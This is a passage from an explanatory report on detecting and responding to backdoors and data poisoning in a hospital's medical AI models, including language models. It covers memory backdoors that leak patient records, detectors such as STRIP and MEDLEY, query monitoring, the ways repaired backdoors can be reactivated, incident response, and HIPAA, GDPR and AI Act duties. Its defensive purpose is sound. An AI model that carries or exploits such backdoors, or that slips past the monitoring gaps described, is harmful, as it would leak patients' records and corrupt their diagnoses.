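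The detectors above look for a wrong label, a fixed sentence or a trigger that changes the model's behaviour in a consistent way. A memory backdoor returns a different patient's record for each trigger, and none of the evaluations described here included one. How well these methods would work is therefore a matter of inference:

| Method | Would it find a memory backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Probably not, because the backdoor doesn't send every image to one label |
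| Weight analysis | Possibly, if its training examples included models with memory backdoors |
| BAIT | Probably not, because there is no single output to find |
| Microsoft's scanner | It might find part of the trigger but fail to recognise what it does |

Microsoft's scanner has the best chance with language models. The text triggers that Luzon and colleagues used all shared one phrase, which therefore appeared very often in the training data, so the model might well reproduce it in the scanner's first step. The scanner would then put the phrase, possibly with an incomplete index code, in front of an ordinary prompt. But without a valid code, the model might not return a record, and the scanner might not detect an unusual reaction.

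A researcher could fairly easily test whether existing backdoor scanners detect this kind of leak by training a small model to return invented notes and running the scanners on it. Until someone does, Eastmere shouldn't accept a clean backdoor scan as evidence that a model won't leak records. Eastmere would learn more by comparing the model's leakage with a trusted model's and, for image classifiers, by checking the entropy of the outputs.

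Data traps, which capture records during fine-tuning, use no trigger. A newly downloaded model also contains none of the hospital's records, so there is no leak to measure. Eastmere would have to find the trap in the parameters before fine-tuning. Weight analysis might do this, but the TrojAI detectors were trained on models with ordinary backdoors.

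## Monitoring a model in use and responding to a suspected case

A backdoor can pass every test before release, but it only does harm when a triggered input reaches the model, and that gives a hospital another chance to catch it. Leaked records also have to pass through the model's answers, unless the attacker has a copy of the model. A hospital can run four kinds of check during use:

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss | Cost to clinicians |
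|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs | Triggers that force the same answer on almost any image | Triggers that work only on some patients | A few more X-rays a day to read without the model |
| Repeated, systematic queries | Someone stepping through a memory backdoor's index, and many membership tests | Attacks that need one query, or that use many accounts | Little, unless a limit blocks a busy department |
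| Identifiers in outputs | Another patient's name or number in a summary | A diagnosis revealed about a patient the user has already named | Delayed summaries, often because of a relative's name |
| Disagreement between models | A wrong answer that only one model gives | A backdoor that both models learned from the same data | Extra cases to read |

### How STRIP checks an input

A trigger that makes a model call any X-ray "normal" should still work when the rest of the image changes. The answer for an ordinary X-ray depends on what the image shows. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built a detector on this difference. It examines each input as it arrives:

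1. Make several copies of the image.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean image.
3. Run the model on every blended copy.
4. Calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities for each copy, and take the average.
5. Flag the original image if the average is below a limit chosen in advance from clean images.

Low entropy is the warning sign in this test, whereas a memory backdoor in a classifier produces high entropy. Suppose Eastmere's classifier has two labels, and its probabilities for the blended copies of an ordinary X-ray range from 60/40 to 90/10. The entropies then range from 0.97 down to 0.47 bits. If a trigger keeps the probability of "normal" at 99% in every copy, the average entropy is only 0.08 bits.

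STRIP may work less well on chest X-rays than on everyday photographs, because two normal chests blended together still look like a normal chest. The model would stay confident, so STRIP would raise a false alarm. Eastmere should therefore blend in X-rays with other diagnoses and use its own images to set the alarm threshold. If the threshold flagged 1% of clean X-rays, a hospital reading 1,000 a day would have 10 false alarms daily. If one X-ray a month contained a trigger, there would be about 300 false alarms for each real one.

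*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the procedure beyond images. The method needs only the model's outputs, so a hospital could use it on a supplier's closed model. But it relies on the trigger working whatever else the input contains. It might miss the intensive-care backdoor that worked mainly on patients heavier than 80 kg, because changing the recorded weight could switch the backdoor off. The method also needs a fixed list of labels, so it doesn't directly suit a model that writes discharge summaries.

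### Watching queries and outputs

An attacker who needs 4,096 queries to rebuild one X-ray uses the model very differently from a radiologist. If Eastmere limited each account to 200 queries a day, the attack would take three weeks. The logs should also let staff search for long runs of nearly identical inputs. The account that automatically forwards every new X-ray needs a much higher limit, so an intruder who took over that account could hide among its normal traffic.

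For text, software can compare each draft summary with the current patient's chart and flag any name or number that isn't there. Suppose Eastmere holds nine-digit insurance numbers for 200,000 patients. A number the model made up at random would match one of them about once in 5,000 times, so a match is strong evidence of a leak. Names are harder to judge, because summaries properly mention relatives and doctors.

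This check has a serious gap. In the family-practice experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues, the attacker typed in the patient's name and the model returned the diagnosis, so the output contained no new identifier to flag. Eastmere can reduce this risk by letting staff query the model only about patients whose charts they already have permission to open.

### Returning labels without confidence scores

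A hospital can also have the model return only a label, such as "normal", without a confidence score such as 97%. This blocks the usual form of the Likelihood Ratio Attack and a memory backdoor that relies on a classifier's scores.

Returning only the label, without a confidence score, does not stop membership inference. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, changed inputs slightly and checked whether the labels changed. A model's label tends to withstand more noise on an image it trained on, so the amount of noise needed to change the label is a rough substitute for the confidence score. They found this as effective as attacks that use scores. Only differential privacy or strong regularization, which penalizes large parameter values during training, meaningfully reduced the leakage. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only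 Exposures*, also found that label-only attacks sometimes beat earlier score-based ones.

Both comparisons came before the Likelihood Ratio Attack, which set a higher standard. *OSLO* (2024) notes that existing label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle to identify members at low false-positive rates. Hiding scores therefore makes an attack harder to carry out and easier to notice. However, *OSLO* also introduces a label-only attack designed to need a single query, which a query limit would not stop.

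Hiding the scores also deprives clinicians of useful information, because a "normal" at 51% deserves a closer look than one at 99%. Eastmere could show scores to its own radiologists and return only labels to outside users.

### Comparing independently trained models

Abtahi and colleagues propose MEDLEY, a system for running several different models on the same cases and investigating where they disagree. It would compare models from different suppliers, and the current version of a model with earlier ones. Since radiologists themselves disagree on about 3–5% of cases, the system would first measure the hospital's normal rate of disagreement, then look for sudden increases for one patient group or diagnosis.

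Suppose two models normally disagree on 4% of X-rays, and 1,500 of Eastmere's X-rays each month come from patients over 80. Staff would expect about 60 disagreements a month in this group, with a standard deviation of about 8. They would notice if a backdoor added 30 disagreements to that total, but not if it added three. A doctor would catch those three only by re-reading every X-ray on which the models disagree, or about 40 a day if Eastmere takes 1,000 X-rays a day.

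Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs, training methods and data are unlikely to share a weakness. Of these differences, data matters most, because in the 2021 intensive-care experiment three types of model all learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned records. A second model with a different design would therefore add little protection if it were trained on the same archive. Comparing a model with last year's version also fails if that version was trained on the poisoned records too.

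Nobody has tested MEDLEY as a poisoning detector in a hospital, and Abtahi and colleagues say that its computing needs, number of alerts and false-positive rate are unknown. They also favour models whose answers software can check against fixed rules, such as a dental system that turns video into 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements. Such rules would catch tampering that produces impossible measurements, but not tampering that makes a model miss pneumonia, because "no pneumonia" is a plausible answer.

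### What to do first

The order of the response matters, because an early repair can destroy the evidence:

1. **Restrict access.** Eastmere should cut off outside users and move clinicians to an older version or to working without the model. The older version is safe only if it predates the tampering. Legal deadlines may already be running.
2. **Preserve everything.** The team should copy and hash the model's parameters, training data, code, software libraries, settings and query logs. These copies contain patient records and need the same protection as the originals.
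3. **Test for leakage.** On an isolated copy, the team should repeat the measurements it took on the trusted model and search the logs for records the model has already revealed.
4. **Find the source.** The team should trace suspicious records to the accounts that filed them and compare the code and starting model with their approved versions.
5. **Retrain from a trusted version.** This means a starting model and code that the team has reason to trust, and data without the suspect records.
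6. **Retest.** If the team has found the trigger, it can now measure the attack success rate directly. It should also repeat the leakage tests and check accuracy for each diagnosis.

Eastmere should search its archive for past inputs that contained the trigger and have doctors re-read those cases, because a corrected model doesn't help patients whom the old one misdiagnosed.

### Why repair can leave the backdoor in place

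Retraining is slow, so a hospital may prefer to repair the model it has. Pruning removes units that stay inactive on clean images, which may serve only the backdoor. An attacker who expects this can build the backdoor into units that the model also uses for its ordinary task. The other common method is to fine-tune the model on clean data.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a very low attack success rate after repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. It describes two ways to reactivate a backdoor, either by retuning the repaired model or by using only queries.

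The simple classifier described earlier shows how this can happen. A collapsed lung scores −3, and the trigger adds w, which is 6 after poisoning. Suppose repair reduces w to 2.9. A triggered image now scores −0.1, so the model gives "normal" a probability of 47.5% and correctly reports a collapsed lung. On images like this one, the attack success rate is zero. But raising w by just over 0.1 would restore the backdoor, while a model that never had one would need an increase of more than 3.

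Fine-tuning on clean images may not weaken a backdoor much. In that example it would leave w at 6, since clean images never contain the mark. In a real network the backdoor shares parameters with the ordinary task, so fine-tuning can disturb it. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) presents an improved form of this repair. It acknowledges that such methods can reduce the model's accuracy, because the small clean dataset they use may not cover everything the model learned. In a hospital, accuracy would probably fall first on rare diseases. The paper concludes that safety-critical uses need defences with a mathematical proof, which it leaves for future work.

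Retraining has better evidence behind it, if the team first removes most of the poison. In one of Tran and colleagues' spectral-signature tests, retraining nearly eliminated the attack even though some poisoned samples remained. Retraining won't help if the backdoor came with the downloaded starting model and the team uses that model again.

The case for retraining is even stronger when a model leaks patient records, because Li, Qian and colleagues found that most of what a medical language model has memorized can survive fine-tuning. If Eastmere had no alternative, it could use a repaired model for a few days with doctors checking every answer, but it should replace that model with a retrained one.

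### A suspected leak at Eastmere

Suppose a doctor drafts a discharge summary and finds in it the insurance number of another patient, a woman Eastmere treated four years ago. The number appears nowhere in the current patient's chart, but a referral letter there contains an odd phrase.

The team runs an isolated copy of the model 200 times with the phrase and 200 times without it. The number appears 160 times with the phrase and twice without. That looks like a trigger, but it could have an innocent explanation. If the phrase is a clinic's standard heading and also appears in the woman's own notes, the model may simply have memorized the two together. The team needs further tests:

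| Test | Result that suggests ordinary memorization | Result that suggests tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training notes for the phrase | It is a standard heading in genuine notes | It appears in notes that match no real visit |
| Search for the text around her number | Staff copied it, with her number, through 30 of her notes | A hundred notes repeat it with random digits |
| Change part of the phrase | The model stops revealing records | The model returns other patients' records in a regular order |
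| Retrain with trusted code and the same notes | The new model leaks as much | The new model leaks much less |
| Compare files with their approved hashes | All match | Something changed after approval |

No single row is enough to establish whether a model was poisoned. Matching hashes are weak evidence that it has not been, since the poisoning may have happened before the model was approved. In the fourth row, a new model that leaks as much as the original rules out altered code as the cause, but the notes themselves might still be poisoned.

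Suppose the search finds 100 suspicious notes from one account. The team can test their effect by training three models with those notes and three without, keeping the woman's genuine notes in all six. If her number ranks among the first three of a billion candidates in every model trained with the suspicious notes, and no higher than ten-millionth in the others, the suspicious notes caused the leak. If her number ranks first in all six, the suspicious notes weren't needed for the leak, and the 30 copied notes are a more likely cause. The team should still repeat the test with a different starting model, because a neural phishing attack can also arrive in a downloaded model.

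Even if the cause were innocent and Eastmere had no culprit to find, the model would still have disclosed a patient's number, and Eastmere would have to stop using it until the leak was fixed.

### Legal duties in late 2026

In the US, the Breach Notification Rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law, presumes that an improper disclosure of unsecured health information is a breach. A hospital can rebut this by showing a low probability that the information was compromised. It must consider what the information was, who received it, whether they actually saw it and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. If it can't show this low probability, it must tell the affected patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, it must also notify the federal health department within the same period. The rule excludes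 some accidental disclosures between authorized staff at one hospital. This exclusion might cover Eastmere's doctor but not an outside user.

The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, sets a shorter deadline. Under Article 33, an organization must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The GDPR counts unauthorized alteration of personal data as a breach, so poisoning a hospital's stored records may qualify even if nothing leaks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches. A hospital should plan for 72 hours unless it has confirmed that this change is in force.

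Both laws can require notification even if no one has proved an attack. Query logs can show whose information the model revealed. Without them, Eastmere might have to assume that everyone in the training data was affected.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and attacks on confidentiality. An X-ray classifier that needs outside approval as a medical device is a high-risk system. These duties fall mainly on the system's provider, but a hospital that builds a model for its own use may count as a provider.

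Article 15 doesn't yet apply to such devices. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm CMS says the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for devices could change again before then. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* describes a separate Commission proposal, from December 2025, to make the EU's medical device regulations the main law for medical AI.

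Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a manufacturer seeking approval for a device that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale, provide updates, and list the device's software components. FDA, the US device regulator, explains these duties in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026. The guidance's other recommendations aren't binding. They include telling users how the device records evidence of a security incident, which a hospital should ask about before it buys.

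The FDA's guidance lets manufacturers submit less security documentation for changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it lists "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity" as one such change. Retraining a model on new data could fit that description, even though retraining is when poisoned data enters the model.

In a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA addresses the problem more directly. It asks manufacturers how they obtained any pretrained model and what data it was trained on. The National Law Review reports that the draft also names data poisoning and data leakage as threats. But its pages are marked "Not for Implementation", and the security company Blue Goat Cyber still describes it as a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance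 priorities for fiscal 2027. In August 2026 the FDA also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale.

### Does privacy law hinder detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that patient privacy laws make poisoning harder to detect. Finding a coordinated attack may require comparing records across many patients and hospitals, which HIPAA and the GDPR restrict. A hospital could then need evidence of an attack to justify the comparison, but have no other way to get that evidence. They add that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

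The law gives a hospital more freedom to search its own records than this suggests. HIPAA allows a hospital to use them without patients' permission for health care operations, which include assessing quality. Abtahi and colleagues list approval by an ethics board among the conditions, but that requirement comes from the rules on research. HIPAA's Security Rule also requires hospitals to protect electronic records from improper alteration and to review system activity regularly. Searching an archive for mislabelled duplicates fits these duties well.

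The GDPR is less straightforward. It recognizes network and information security as a legitimate interest, but public authorities can't rely on that basis for their official tasks, so a public hospital may need another legal basis. Processing health data also requires a specific exemption. Abtahi and colleagues cite the one for the quality and safety of health care, but it depends on EU or national law, so whether it applies can differ between countries. They also state that automated pattern analysis with significant effects requires explicit consent. But the article they mean restricts decisions made solely by software, and flagging a record for a person to check is probably not such a decision.

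Some poisoning would look like bias, for example if it made a model miss cancers in one ethnic group. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment extends the legal basis for certain bias-detection work. Hospitals that check for bias under this provision might also find such an attack.

Sharing data between hospitals is harder, but many checks don't require sharing patient records. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, the poisoned one had 1,250 labels that disagreed with the radiologist's report, and the other nine had about 1,000 each. The hospitals could compare these totals without exchanging any records. If each patient could change a total by at most one, adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 would give differential privacy with an ε of 1, and an excess of 250 would still be obvious. US hospitals can also share a "limited data set", which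 leaves out names and most other identifiers, under a data use agreement.

Totals would not reveal an attack spread thinly across hospitals. If paid actors gave a total of 250 false histories, split evenly among ten hospitals, each hospital would receive only 25, fewer than the normal variation of about 31. Investigators would have to compare the wording of notes from different hospitals, and privacy law could cause real delay. This scenario remains speculative.

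Abtahi and colleagues concede that both laws permit security work and that the obstacles are operational hurdles "rather than insurmountable legal barriers". They don't compare hospitals under stricter and looser rules, so the size of any delay is unknown. Their claim that hospitals hold back out of caution is better supported. A regulator could reduce that caution by stating clearly which poisoning checks hospitals may run. The European Health Data Space, which will connect health data across 27 countries, offers an early opportunity to do this, since the Commission has until March 2027 to adopt its detailed rules.
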